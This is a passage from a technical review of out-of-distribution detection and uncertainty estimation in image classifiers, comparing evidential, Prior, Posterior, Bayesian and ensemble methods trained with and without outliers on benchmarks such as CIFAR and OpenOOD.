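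Some of the successes are also debatable. One test of the 2018 digit classifier used a second collection of handwritten digits, which differ from the training digits mainly in lacking a blank margin. The Prior Network separated the two collections with an AUROC of 99.7%, against 92.9% for an ordinary network. But the network's labels are valid for both collections, so a user might prefer it to classify the new digits rather than flag them as outliers.

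A Dirichlet target can lower the precision while still favouring the correct class, which a uniform target can't do. Malinin and Gales used the target (2, 1, …, 1) for adversarial images. With ten classes, the correct class still has the highest average probability, 18%, but the precision is 11 instead of 110. They then attacked the CIFAR-10 network with a 1,000-step search designed to evade the detector. At the threshold where the share of successful, undetected attacks equals the share of natural images wrongly rejected, that share was 25%, compared with 50%, the maximum possible, for the other defences they tested. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller. A similar target might suit a cartoon of a cat, since "cat" is still the right answer.

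### Evidential classification

Several methods try to obtain a sensible precision from in-distribution data alone. Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced the best known, evidential deep learning, in 2018. Their network outputs a non-negative amount of "evidence" eₖ for each class, and the Dirichlet parameters are αₖ = eₖ + 1. The uncertainty score is K/α₀, where K is the number of classes and α₀ is the sum of the αₖ. With three classes and no evidence, the score is 1. With evidence of (27, 0, 0), it is 0.1.

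The loss adds a KL term to the average squared error of class probabilities drawn from the predicted Dirichlet. The KL term pushes the evidence for wrong classes towards zero, and its weight grows over the first ten passes through the data. Both terms are computed only on ID inputs. Unfamiliar inputs are meant to produce little evidence for any class, but nothing in the loss requires this.

Dirichlet networks can work without training outliers in simple cases. Ulmer and colleagues trained an evidential network on two petal measurements from three species of iris. For a flower far from all the training data, the network predicted an almost flat Dirichlet distribution, while both an ensemble of 50 networks and a set of 50 Monte Carlo dropout predictions still favoured two of the species. However, this is only one point in a two-dimensional space, and a network can go wrong in many more ways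 with photographs.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites work reporting that the original method lowers its confidence near the boundaries between classes but remains highly confident on OOD inputs. Several successors have therefore reintroduced outliers into training. One adds an extra class for them, another trains the network to assign them high uncertainty, and others generate them with an autoencoder or a GAN. These methods still face the usual difficulty of choosing outliers.

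### Evidential regression

For regression, the corresponding network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β (γ and β mean different things here than in Prior Networks). The prediction is γ, and the aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1). The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, so ν acts like a count of observations. If the aleatoric variance is 2, the epistemic variance is 0.5 for ν = 4 and 0.02 for ν = 100.

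The labels can't determine ν, because the likelihood of a label depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 3, the settings β = 4, ν = 1 and β = 6, ν = 3 both make this ratio 8, so they fit every label equally well. But the first splits the total variance of 4 into 2 aleatoric and 2 epistemic, while the second splits it into 3 aleatoric and 1 epistemic.

Because β can shrink along with ν without worsening the fit, the fit alone doesn't determine ν, and a penalty in the loss, |y − γ| · (2ν + α), has to do so. The penalty favours a smaller ν wherever predictions miss their labels, even if the labels are just noisy. With noisy labels, the exact minimum of the loss would therefore make all of the variance epistemic, however many labels there were, though practical training may stop well short of this. Ulmer and colleagues report a related complaint, that the network can lower its loss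 by reducing ν instead of improving its predictions. One proposed remedy ties ν to β through a constant that the user picks, so the split between epistemic and aleatoric variance becomes partly the user's choice.

### Posterior Networks

Posterior Networks, which Bertrand Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, replace free outputs with a density estimate. An encoder turns the image into a vector of features z, and a normalizing flow for each class estimates the density of z among that class's training images. The parameters are

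αₖ = 1 + Nₖ · p(z|k)

where Nₖ is the number of training images in class k. With 5,000 images of cats, a density of 0.02 gives the cat class a parameter of 101, and a density of one in a million gives 1.005. If an input's features lie far from those of every class, the output returns to the flat prior without any training on outliers.

This is an advantage over evidential networks, whose outputs on unfamiliar inputs can take any value. But it only works if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features, and the encoder learns its features from ID data alone. If unseen dogs get features like those of cats, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the density model will assign them many pseudo-observations of cats.

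### Can class labels teach a network how ignorant it is?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of loss. A network can learn the probability of a class from labels because the right probability minimises the average cross-entropy. To learn a distribution over probabilities in the same way, it would need a sample of different probabilities for the same input, but no such sample exists because there is only one true probability. The right amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on what the learner knows, and the data contain no correct value for it.

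Their main example is a coin. Suppose it lands heads in three of four tosses, and the learner predicts a Dirichlet for its bias. The loss is the average error of a probability drawn from that Dirichlet. With squared error, the loss equals the error of the mean plus the variance, so the learner does best with a mean of 0.75 and no variance. The result is the same after 4,000 tosses with 3,000 heads. Bayes' rule with a flat prior instead gives a standard deviation of 0.18 after four tosses and 0.007 after 4,000.

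Evidential methods usually avoid this collapse with a second term that keeps the prediction close to a flat prior. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out what the combination produces. If λ is now the weight of the prior term, the best parameters for several of these losses are

αₖ = 1 + p(k|x)/λ

The optimum does not depend on the number of training examples. For the coin with λ = 1, it is (1.75, 1.25) after four tosses and after 4,000, as if the learner had been trained on a single toss. With λ = 0.01, it is (76, 26), as if the learner had been trained on a hundred.

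For a single coin, one could set λ to 1/N and recover Bayes' rule exactly. A classifier has a different amount of relevant data for each input, perhaps thousands of tabby cats and one hairless cat, and a single λ can't match them all. Posterior Networks are designed to account for these differences through the density, but Shen and colleagues show that the networks' loss has the same fixed target. A flexible enough encoder can spread its features out as Nₖ grows, which lowers the density and keeps the pseudo-counts at that target.

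### Does the criticism apply to networks trained on outliers?

Shen and colleagues treat Prior Networks and Posterior Networks as cases of one objective that differ mainly in whether they include an outlier term. In a Prior Network, the objective's 1/λ becomes β, which Malinin and Gales set by hand to 100 or 1,000. With β = 100, the target precision for a cat-dog classifier is about 102 for both the tabby and the hairless cat, wherever p(i|x) is close to 1. The pseudo-observation methods for regression have the same defect, since their targets don't weaken as data accumulate.

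Training outliers let a network learn p(i|x) in the ordinary way, which class labels alone can't do, because whether a training image is an outlier is a fact. The part of the precision that depends on p(i|x) therefore has a correct value for any given set of outliers. The objection about missing ground truth doesn't apply to that part, but it does apply to calling the result epistemic uncertainty. For example, adding thousands of aeroplanes to the training outliers makes the network's output on aeroplanes more reliably flat, so the network learns its apparent ignorance about them from data.

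Malinin and Gales partly anticipated this objection in 2018. Their framework has a separate term for uncertainty about the weights, which they set aside by assuming that one trained network is good enough. Ulmer and colleagues also distinguish distributional from epistemic uncertainty. On this reading, a Prior Network was never meant to track the number of training examples. But the 2019 paper treats "distributional", "knowledge" and "epistemic" uncertainty as names for the same thing, so the criticism of that stronger claim is fair.

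Another defence is that the methods work. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) observes that many researchers claim state-of-the-art results in tasks such as OOD detection and active learning. Shen and colleagues accept that the methods can do well on such tasks, but conclude from their own experiments that the methods are essentially OOD detectors and succeed despite poor uncertainty estimates. This is plausible, because Paplhám and colleagues found a weak correlation between detecting OOD images and identifying regret.

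Others have changed the loss. Gao and colleagues describe a relaxed version of evidential learning that drops the variance from the squared error, which removes the incentive towards complete certainty. It also lets the user tune the strength of the prior. But the remaining loss depends only on the average probabilities. For a photograph that is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, evidence of (0, 0) and evidence of (100, 100) give the same loss, so training on the labels again can't teach the network to distinguish "unknown" from "known to be ambiguous".

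A more promising remedy is to supply the sample of probabilities that Bengs and colleagues say is missing. One trains an ensemble, treats its members' predictions for each input as draws from a distribution, and fits a Dirichlet network to them. Malinin and Gales note that the forward KL is then a sensible loss. Shen and colleagues propose a bootstrap version, which trains each model on a different resample of the data, and report better results than existing evidential methods on OOD detection and similar tasks. The target uncertainty can now shrink as data accumulate, because the models agree more.

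Training a Dirichlet network to copy an ensemble requires no outliers, but it loses much of the reduction in computation that made Dirichlet networks attractive, because the ensemble must be trained first. The network also learns to match the ensemble's disagreement only on the training inputs. If those are all images of cats and dogs, its precision on an image of an aeroplane is still an extrapolation. Even a perfect copy would be only as uncertain about aeroplanes as the ensemble is.

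## Do Bayesian networks and ensembles gain from training outliers?

Training on outliers improves OOD detection in Bayesian networks and deep ensembles, much as it does in ordinary networks. But the improvement is in total uncertainty. The epistemic part, which is mainly what people use several networks or a distribution over weights to estimate, may well shrink.

### Adding outliers to Bayesian inference

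Bayesian networks often recognised unfamiliar inputs less well than networks trained with Outlier Exposure, even though the weight settings they average over can disagree away from the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues suspected that Bayesian inference was not to blame. Researchers had used outliers to tune the hyperparameters of Bayesian networks, but apparently not to train them.

Testing this idea requires a likelihood for outliers, meaning a probability for their labels given the weights. Outliers have no labels, so the group tried four ways of supplying them:

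- With a none class, outliers have an ordinary label, so the usual likelihood applies. The group considers this the cleanest option philosophically.
- With soft labels, every label becomes a set of probabilities. A cat has 100% for "cat", and an outlier has the same probability for every class. The network's prediction sets the average of a Dirichlet distribution, which gives the likelihood of each label.
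- With mixed labels, ID images keep their ordinary labels and likelihood, and only the outliers use the Dirichlet.
- With the Outlier Exposure likelihood, each outlier appears once with every class label, so an aeroplane is once a cat and once a dog. The log-likelihood of these labels is the Outlier Exposure penalty with its sign reversed, up to a constant factor.

Soft labels cause a numerical problem for ID images because the Dirichlet log-likelihood contains the logarithm of each probability in the label, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Mixed labels avoid this problem.

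All four methods treat outliers as evidence, so training on them can reduce epistemic uncertainty, just as pseudo-observations do. The Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution to the posterior around the trained weights, makes this easy to calculate. Suppose a cat-dog classifier has one adjustable logit for aeroplanes, with a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1. An aeroplane labelled once as a cat and once as a dog adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the inverse of the variance, which reduces the variance to 0.67. Ten such aeroplanes reduce it to 0.17, so the network becomes more certain that 50/50 is the right prediction.

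### Detection results

Kristiadi and colleagues tested several approximations to Bayesian inference, using the same ImageNet outliers as for Outlier Exposure. These included the Laplace approximation, variational methods, and a Monte Carlo method that collects samples of the weights during training. The variational methods learn a normal distribution for each weight, either in the last layer only or, with Flipout, in all layers.

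The table gives the mean FPR95. The standard network's outlier training is Outlier Exposure, and the other methods use a none class.

| Method | CIFAR-10, no outliers | CIFAR-10, outliers | CIFAR-100, no outliers | CIFAR-100, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 52.4% | 22.8% | 81.0% | 54.0% |
| Laplace approximation | 53.6% | 20.1% | 81.3% | 47.4% |
| Variational, last layer | 36.5% | 28.0% | 77.6% | 49.9% |
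| Flipout | 65.0% | 40.9% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| Monte Carlo | 60.3% | 25.0% | 81.0% | 43.0% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 32.3% | 17.0% | 73.3% | 44.4% |

Every method improved, which supports the group's hypothesis. Without outliers, even the deep ensemble did worse than a single network with Outlier Exposure.

There is less evidence that Bayesian inference adds much once a network has trained on outliers. In the fairest comparison, where both networks use the same uniform target, the Laplace approximation with the Outlier Exposure likelihood had an FPR95 of 23.3% on CIFAR-10 and 53.9% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the standard network with Outlier Exposure. The Laplace approximation did better with a none class, but there is no reported result for a none class without Bayesian inference, so the target could explain the difference. The deep ensemble's 17.0% on CIFAR-10 more strongly suggests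 that averaging several networks helps.

The best choice of likelihood also depended on the data. With the Laplace approximation, soft labels did worst on both CIFAR datasets, with an FPR95 of 38.5% and 60.9%, but best on handwritten digits and clothing. On clothing, they reduced the FPR95 from 68.7% to 4.1%, while the none class reduced it to 8.3%.

As with other explicit methods, the gains were mostly on far-OOD images. With a none class, the CIFAR-10 ensemble's FPR95 fell from 33.9% to 8.1% on house numbers, but only from 52.5% to 51.7% on CIFAR-100 images. The CIFAR-100 ensemble got slightly worse on CIFAR-10 images, where its FPR95 rose from 76.4% to 78.5%. Much of the CIFAR-100 ensemble's average improvement came from uniform noise, where its FPR95 fell from 94.3% to zero. Without that test set, the average improvement shrinks from 29 points to 13.

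The text results show a more serious problem, a large loss of accuracy. For a classifier of question types, the none class reduced the Laplace approximation's FPR95 from 96.4% to zero, but it also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 75.9% to 43.4%. Many users would prefer a deep ensemble trained without outliers, which had an FPR95 of 24.2% and an accuracy of 80.6%.

Bayesian inference may still help in regions that the training outliers don't cover. In a two-dimensional example with outliers only in a square around the data, a network with Outlier Exposure became overconfident far outside the square, while the Laplace versions were less overconfident there.

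### Calibration results

Kristiadi and colleagues also measured the expected calibration error on ID test images:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 10.0% | 14.3% |
| Outlier Exposure | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| Laplace approximation | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| Laplace with none class | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Deep ensemble with none class | 4.8% | 1.7% |

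Outlier Exposure alone worsened calibration on both datasets and on house numbers, but improved it on digits and clothing. Training the ensemble with outliers left its calibration about the same and lowered its accuracy by about one point.

The size of these errors is doubtful, however. The standard digit classifier had an average confidence of 99.1% and an accuracy of 99.4%. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, underconfidence can add at most 0.9 points to the usual ECE. Overconfidence can then add at most 0.6 points, because accuracy was 0.3 points higher than average confidence. The ECE should therefore be no more than 1.5%, but the reported value is 6.4%. The calculation may have given every confidence band equal weight, regardless of how many images it contained.

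A simpler check is to subtract accuracy from average confidence. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 1.9 points for the standard network and 2.3 with Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, the gaps were 8.0 and 8.4. Outlier Exposure therefore seems to have slightly increased overconfidence on in-distribution images.

The none class was also weak in calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The group suggests that corruption makes an image look more like an outlier, so the network moves probability from the correct class to "none".

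### Agreement and disagreement

FPR95 and ECE, as used here, depend on the averaged prediction, so they measure total predictive uncertainty. They cannot show whether that uncertainty arises because the members of an ensemble are individually unsure or because they disagree with each other.

For example, a cat-dog ensemble with two members has a total entropy of 0.693 nats on an aeroplane image if both members predict (0.5, 0.5), or if one predicts (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99). The epistemic part is zero in the first case and 0.637 nats in the second. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes this part as the ensemble's diversity, because it equals the average KL divergence between the members' predictions and the ensemble's.

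Outlier Exposure pushes both members towards (0.5, 0.5), so it can improve detection while epistemic uncertainty falls. Here is an example with more typical predictions:

| Photograph | Members' probabilities for "cat" | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 97% and 93% | 0.199 | 0.004 |
| Aeroplane, before outlier training | 90% and 30% | 0.673 | 0.205 |
| Aeroplane, after outlier training | 52% and 48% | 0.693 | 0.001 |

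The total entropy separates the aeroplane from the cat slightly better after training, but the mutual information, which separated them well before, now ranks the aeroplane as more familiar than the cat. Mutual information alone is therefore a poor OOD score for an ensemble trained with Outlier Exposure.

A "none" class can reduce even the total entropy. If every member of the ensemble gives an aeroplane a 99% probability of "none", the total entropy is low and the members agree. The ensemble detects the aeroplane by the high probability that it belongs to none of the known classes.

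### Why outliers can be aleatoric

Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, argue that aleatoric uncertainty is the right kind for many outliers. People asked whether a picture of a radio shows a cat or a dog can only choose at random, because neither answer is correct. They already know what a radio looks like, so seeing more pictures of radios would not make their answers agree.

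They turn this into a model of how people build datasets. Suppose S annotators label an image independently, and each chooses class y with probability p_y. The image enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability that it enters with label y is p_y^S, and the probability that it has no agreed label is

1 − Σ p_y^S

The chance that annotators disagree is highest when every class is equally likely. With two classes and ten annotators, it is 10% if each annotator has a 99% chance of choosing "cat", 65% at 90% and 99.8% at 50%. The model is a simplification, but it resembles how people made the standard datasets. CIFAR-10 annotators were told that wrongly including an image was worse than leaving one out, and ImageNet required several annotators to agree.

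The formula gives outliers a likelihood. Wang and Aitchison train the network to give in-distribution images a high probability of unanimous agreement on the correct label and outliers a high probability of disagreement. They also learn a constant that adjusts the overall odds of disagreement, since the share of outliers in the training data is arbitrary.

When an outlier resembles a known class, this loss penalizes the network less than Outlier Exposure does for leaning toward that class. With ten annotators and no adjustment to the odds, a 70/30 prediction implies a 97% chance that they disagree, so making the prediction exactly even would barely lower the loss. The network could therefore still lean toward "truck" when shown a school bus.

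They tested the method using a Monte Carlo approximation to Bayesian inference, with outliers from ImageNet. The baselines were a similar Bayesian network trained without outliers and a single network trained with Outlier Exposure. All three used total entropy as the score. The FPR95 figures below are averages over six runs, with OOD inputs as positives.

| ID data and test outliers | Bayesian, no outliers | Outlier Exposure | Bayesian with outliers |
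|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normally distributed noise | 13.9% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, blobs | 35.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, textures | 37.6% | 52.2% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 28.6% | 19.4% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-100, normally distributed noise | 14.5% | 32.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, blobs | 30.0% | 36.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, textures | 69.7% | 76.7% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 52.2% | 63.7% | 42.7% |

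The combined method did best on every test set, including a second kind of noise. But the Outlier Exposure baseline looks weak. On CIFAR-100 it did worse on four of the five test sets than a Bayesian network that never saw an outlier, whereas it produced large gains in other experiments. The comparison with Outlier Exposure also changes both the loss and the method of inference, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. The evaluation has no near-OOD test, such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

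The argument is stronger than the experiment. If a network must classify an image of an aeroplane as either "cat" or "dog", an even split is a sensible prediction. A network that has learned this from outliers has learned something true, so its epistemic uncertainty about the prediction should fall. It would be a mistake to criticise Outlier Exposure for making networks confident that there is no good answer, but it is also a mistake to call the result epistemic uncertainty.

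Wang and Aitchison limit their claim to inputs without a well-defined label. This excludes a cartoon of a cat, because annotators would agree on its label. A network's uncertainty about the cartoon is epistemic, since more examples could reduce it. Wolves are a less clear case, because annotators who had to choose between "cat" and "dog" might all choose "dog". Wang and Aitchison avoid this difficulty in their model by assuming that annotators answer randomly whenever an image is OOD.

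### Training ensembles to disagree

Another option is to use outliers to increase epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) points out that ordinary ensemble training does not explicitly tie the diversity of the members' predictions to an input's distance from the training data.

Researchers often assume that diversity rises on OOD inputs anyway. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) treats this as a hypothesis and derives a demanding test for it. If diversity is a separate source of information, ensemble members should disagree more on OOD inputs than on ID inputs with the same average individual uncertainty. An ensemble trained perfectly with Outlier Exposure would fail this test on its training outliers. If it classified cats and dogs, every member would give 50/50 for both an aeroplane and a hopelessly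 blurred photograph of a cat or dog, so diversity would be zero for both.

The Agree to Disagree method explicitly trains ensembles for diversity. According to *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), its loss combines the usual cross-entropy, which makes every member fit the labelled ID data, with a term that rewards each pair of members for disagreeing on unlabelled OOD examples.

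For two classes, a simple penalty of this kind is

−log[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

where p and q are the two members' probabilities for "cat". The expression in brackets is the chance that labels drawn from the two predictions differ. This penalty and the Outlier Exposure penalty favour different solutions:

| Members' probabilities for "cat" | Outlier Exposure penalty | Disagreement penalty | Mutual information |
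|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 2.31 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 99% and 99% | 2.31 | 3.92 | 0 |

Outlier Exposure and the disagreement penalty both penalise a cat-dog ensemble that confidently calls the aeroplane a cat. With two members, the Outlier Exposure loss is lowest when both are uncertain, while the disagreement penalty is lowest when they confidently give opposite answers. If an ensemble has more members than classes, some pairs have to agree. In a cat-dog ensemble of five, at most six of the ten pairs can give different answers.

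Outlier collections often contain ID images, and disagreement on those would be harmful. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) proposes training ensemble members to disagree on unlabelled OOD images but agree on unlabelled ID ones. Each member should give ID images their correct label and all other images its own fixed label. In a cat-dog ensemble, one member would label aeroplanes as cats and the other would label them as dogs, but both would still label cats and dogs correctly.

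The paper proves that its procedure produces this pattern in a synthetic setting. It also reports that some earlier methods detected new classes poorly because their ensemble members did not disagree enough on OOD data. It argues that the disagreement should carry over to new images because smooth classifiers should treat them like similar unlabelled ones. However, this argument only covers new outliers from the same distributions as the unlabelled outliers. It does not show that an ensemble trained to disagree about one kind of outlier, such as aeroplanes, will disagree about another, such as wolves.

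*Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2019) encourages the members of a regression ensemble to disagree across all possible inputs instead of on a chosen set of outliers. It tests this on 38 datasets of proteins binding to DNA, nine standard regression datasets and a collection of face photographs, and reports significantly better predictions and calibration on OOD examples, with no loss of performance on ID data. The method also helped in Bayesian optimisation, where a model uses its uncertainty to decide what to try next. This is evidence that extra disagreement can improve decisions as well as OOD scores, though it doesn't show how the approach would work for photographs of unfamiliar classes.

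Disagreement among networks on outliers is closer to epistemic uncertainty than a uniform prediction is. A network that calls aeroplanes cats and one that calls them dogs can both fit labelled images of cats and dogs, so a good sample of plausible networks might include both. An ordinary ensemble may contain only one kind, and the extra loss corrects this.

But the loss also sets how much the members disagree, so their apparent ignorance is learned from the outliers, as it is in Prior Networks. For a radio or an aeroplane, the disagreement also misrepresents the situation Wang and Aitchison describe, because neither confident answer is right.

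Some methods aim to make networks more diverse without training on outliers. *Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) proposes spreading a distribution of weights as widely as possible around a trained network. It also describes a related method, DARE, which enlarges the weights of each ensemble member while keeping the training loss below a threshold. Both methods search for networks that still fit the ID data but may behave differently elsewhere. This matches the definition of epistemic uncertainty better than training ensemble members to disagree on particular images, but it gives less control over where they disagree.

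### When more ID data makes detection worse

Even a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty may be a poor OOD score. Li and colleagues showed this with a linear layer trained to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of an ImageNet-trained network. They used a Laplace approximation to the posterior over the layer's weights. As they added ID training data, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network with fixed weights.

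Suppose a two-class classifier wrongly favours "dog" for an OOD image, with an average logit of 4. If the logit's variance is 9, averaging over the posterior gives a confidence of about 87%. If more ID data shrinks the variance to nearly zero while the average stays at 4, the confidence in "dog" rises to 98%.

Li and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, not about whether an input is OOD. With unlimited ID data, the posterior settles on one model, but outliers still exist, so low epistemic uncertainty doesn't mean that an input is ID.

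This argument is convincing for the model they tested, but the collapse is not inevitable. A linear layer on fixed features has a limited number of weights, and ID data can determine most of them. If aeroplanes activated a feature that never appeared in the ID data, the weight on that feature would keep its prior uncertainty. A more flexible model can stay uncertain outside the ID data however much ID data it is trained on, as in Young's example with training data only at x = 0.

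Shrinking uncertainty also doesn't always spoil the ranking. Suppose a model predicts wx, with a prior variance of 1 for w, and trains on n labels at x = 1 with noise variance 1. The epistemic variance is 1/(n + 1) at x = 1 and 9/(n + 1) at x = 3. With 899 labels, these variances are about 0.001 and 0.01, but the second is still nine times the first. A score based only on epistemic variance would rank the two inputs correctly at any sample size, although a fixed threshold would eventually miss the outlier. A score based on total confidence would lose the signal as the epistemic part became negligible.

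An epistemic OOD score therefore depends on the amount of ID data and on the model's assumptions outside it. With a none class, the network can more accurately estimate the probability that an input belongs to the ID data as it trains on more ID images and outliers. This score need not fade even when almost no epistemic uncertainty is left, so a none class is a better basis for detection when suitable outliers are available.

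## How do explicit and implicit methods compare on the same benchmarks?

Training on outliers helps most when the test outliers come from a similar source. Otherwise, methods that never train on outliers often do as well or better, and using a better scoring rule can matter more than training on outliers.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Comparisons of explicit and implicit methods need to control most carefully for the similarity between training and test outliers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first version of the benchmark used some of the same classes for both, which favoured explicit methods. Version 1.5 keeps the classes separate.

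Tuning has sometimes favoured implicit methods. Several earlier methods, including some that never train on outliers, were tuned on the test outliers themselves. OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate validation outliers for tuning, from classes that don't appear in the test sets. But many methods that train without outliers still need some for tuning.

Augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, can also change how the methods compare. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Outlier Exposure raised the near-OOD AUROC from 83.3% to 84.8%. RegMixup, an augmentation that adds blends of training images and their labels, raised it to 84.1% without using outliers. Using RegMixup in only the baseline would roughly halve the apparent benefit of Outlier Exposure.

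The scoring rule can matter even more. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, scored the same ordinary classifiers in two ways. On time series with several variables, scoring by the largest class probability gave a near-OOD FPR95 of 62.5%, with ID inputs as the positives. Scoring by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the class averages relative to the features' usual spread, reduced this to 18.2%. But they scored Outlier Exposure only by the largest probability, which gave 76.1%, and compared it with methods scored by distance. That comparison provides little evidence about whether Outlier Exposure is a good way to train.

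The choice of test images can also put one score at a disadvantage. *GAFD-CC* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared scores for an ImageNet classifier on six test sets. One of them, ImageNet-O, contains images chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently misclassify them. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 28.6% on this set, far below chance. Without ImageNet-O, the average advantage of the paper's own score over softmax confidence falls from about 16 points to about 10.

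Comparisons should also control for architecture and training time. Earlier results on CIFAR-100 showed that changing the network could improve Outlier Exposure more than better targets did. When an explicit method fine-tunes a trained classifier, the baseline should get the same extra training without the outliers.

### Results on OpenOOD

For CIFAR and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times per method, for 100 passes through the data each time, although some methods kept their official settings. The training outliers for CIFAR came from 597 ImageNet classes that appear in none of the test sets. Those for ImageNet-200 came from the other 800 classes of standard ImageNet.

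The table gives the AUROC for Outlier Exposure and four methods that use no real outliers. Relative Mahalanobis distance compares an input's distance from the nearest class with its distance from the training data as a whole. VOS generates outliers in feature space.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
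| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Energy score | 87.6% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 80.2% | 82.9% | 82.6% | 88.1% |
| VOS | 87.7% | 90.8% | 80.9% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 89.0% |

Outlier Exposure did best on near-OOD images and less well on far-OOD ones, which seems to contradict the earlier experiments, where it mostly helped with far-OOD images. The difference probably arises because half of the near-OOD average for CIFAR comes from Tiny ImageNet, whose images come from the same collection as the training outliers. Wan and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure separated Tiny ImageNet from CIFAR-100 almost perfectly on this benchmark. If it did so here too, its near-OOD average of 88.3% implies an AUROC of only about 77% on CIFAR-10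 images, so most of the eight-point gain must have come from Tiny ImageNet.

On ImageNet-200, Outlier Exposure was slightly worse at far-OOD detection than softmax confidence. Like the training outliers, one of the near-OOD sets comes from a larger version of ImageNet, while the far-OOD sets come from other collections. Zhang and colleagues also defined "near" and "far" differently for ImageNet. Its many varied classes made it hard to judge which images resembled the ID data, so they grouped the test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors.

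On each of the three datasets, at least one method that uses no real outliers beat Outlier Exposure on far-OOD images. LogitNorm, which stops the network from lowering its loss by making all its logits larger, reached 96.7% on CIFAR-10. G-ODIN, which splits the classifier's output into two learned parts, reached 85.7% on CIFAR-100. ASH, which removes many of an input's feature activations before computing the score, reached 93.9% on ImageNet-200. But no method did best on every benchmark, and ASH scored only 75.3% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, well below softmax confidence.

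Other explicit methods did worse than Outlier Exposure. MCD, which trains two classifier heads to disagree about outliers, had a near-OOD AUROC of 91.0% on CIFAR-10 but only 77.1% on CIFAR-100, where softmax confidence reached 80.3%. RotPred, which uses no outliers but trains the network to recognise how an image has been rotated as well as to classify it, reached 92.7% on CIFAR-10, higher than MCD. The main results don't include deep ensembles, but in experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues, an ensemble trained without outliers did worse than a single network trained with Outlier Exposure.

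The benchmark has no outlier-trained results for the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues explain that it is hard to find training outliers that don't overlap with the test sets, and that no explicit method had shown success at this scale. Outlier-free methods did improve detection on this dataset. ASH raised the near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 78.2% and the far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 95.7%. Training with AugMix, which combines several altered versions of an image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC to 82.2%.

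### Counting altered images as in-distribution

The ID images in these tests are ordinary photographs, so a detector could flag every cartoon of a cat as OOD without lowering its score. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore includes a "full-spectrum" test, which adds covariate-shifted images to the ID data. The added images include blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. The detector should accept all of these and still reject images of unfamiliar classes.

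Full-spectrum detection counts both ordinary and altered photographs as ID, so its AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two groups, weighted by their size. If a detector scores 90% with ordinary photographs and 60% with an equal number of altered ones, its full-spectrum AUROC is 75%. Zhang and colleagues found full-spectrum detection much harder for all current approaches, although augmentation helped.

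Unsurprisingly, explicit training doesn't solve this. The usual outlier losses train a network to reject outliers, but not to group a cartoon of a cat with photographs of cats. Augmentation can train it to do that if the alterations resemble those it will encounter.

### Distance-aware networks

The scores above fail if the network gives an aeroplane the same features as a cat. Distance-aware networks are designed to prevent this overlap using only in-distribution data.

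SNGP, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses residual layers, which add a learned change g(x) to their input, so that h(x) = x + g(x). A technique called spectral normalisation limits how much g can vary. If g(x) and g(x′) differ by at most c times the distance between x and x′, and c is below 1, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

With c = 0.5, one layer can at most halve the distance between two inputs, so three layers leave at least an eighth of it. Inputs that start far apart therefore can't end up with the same features.

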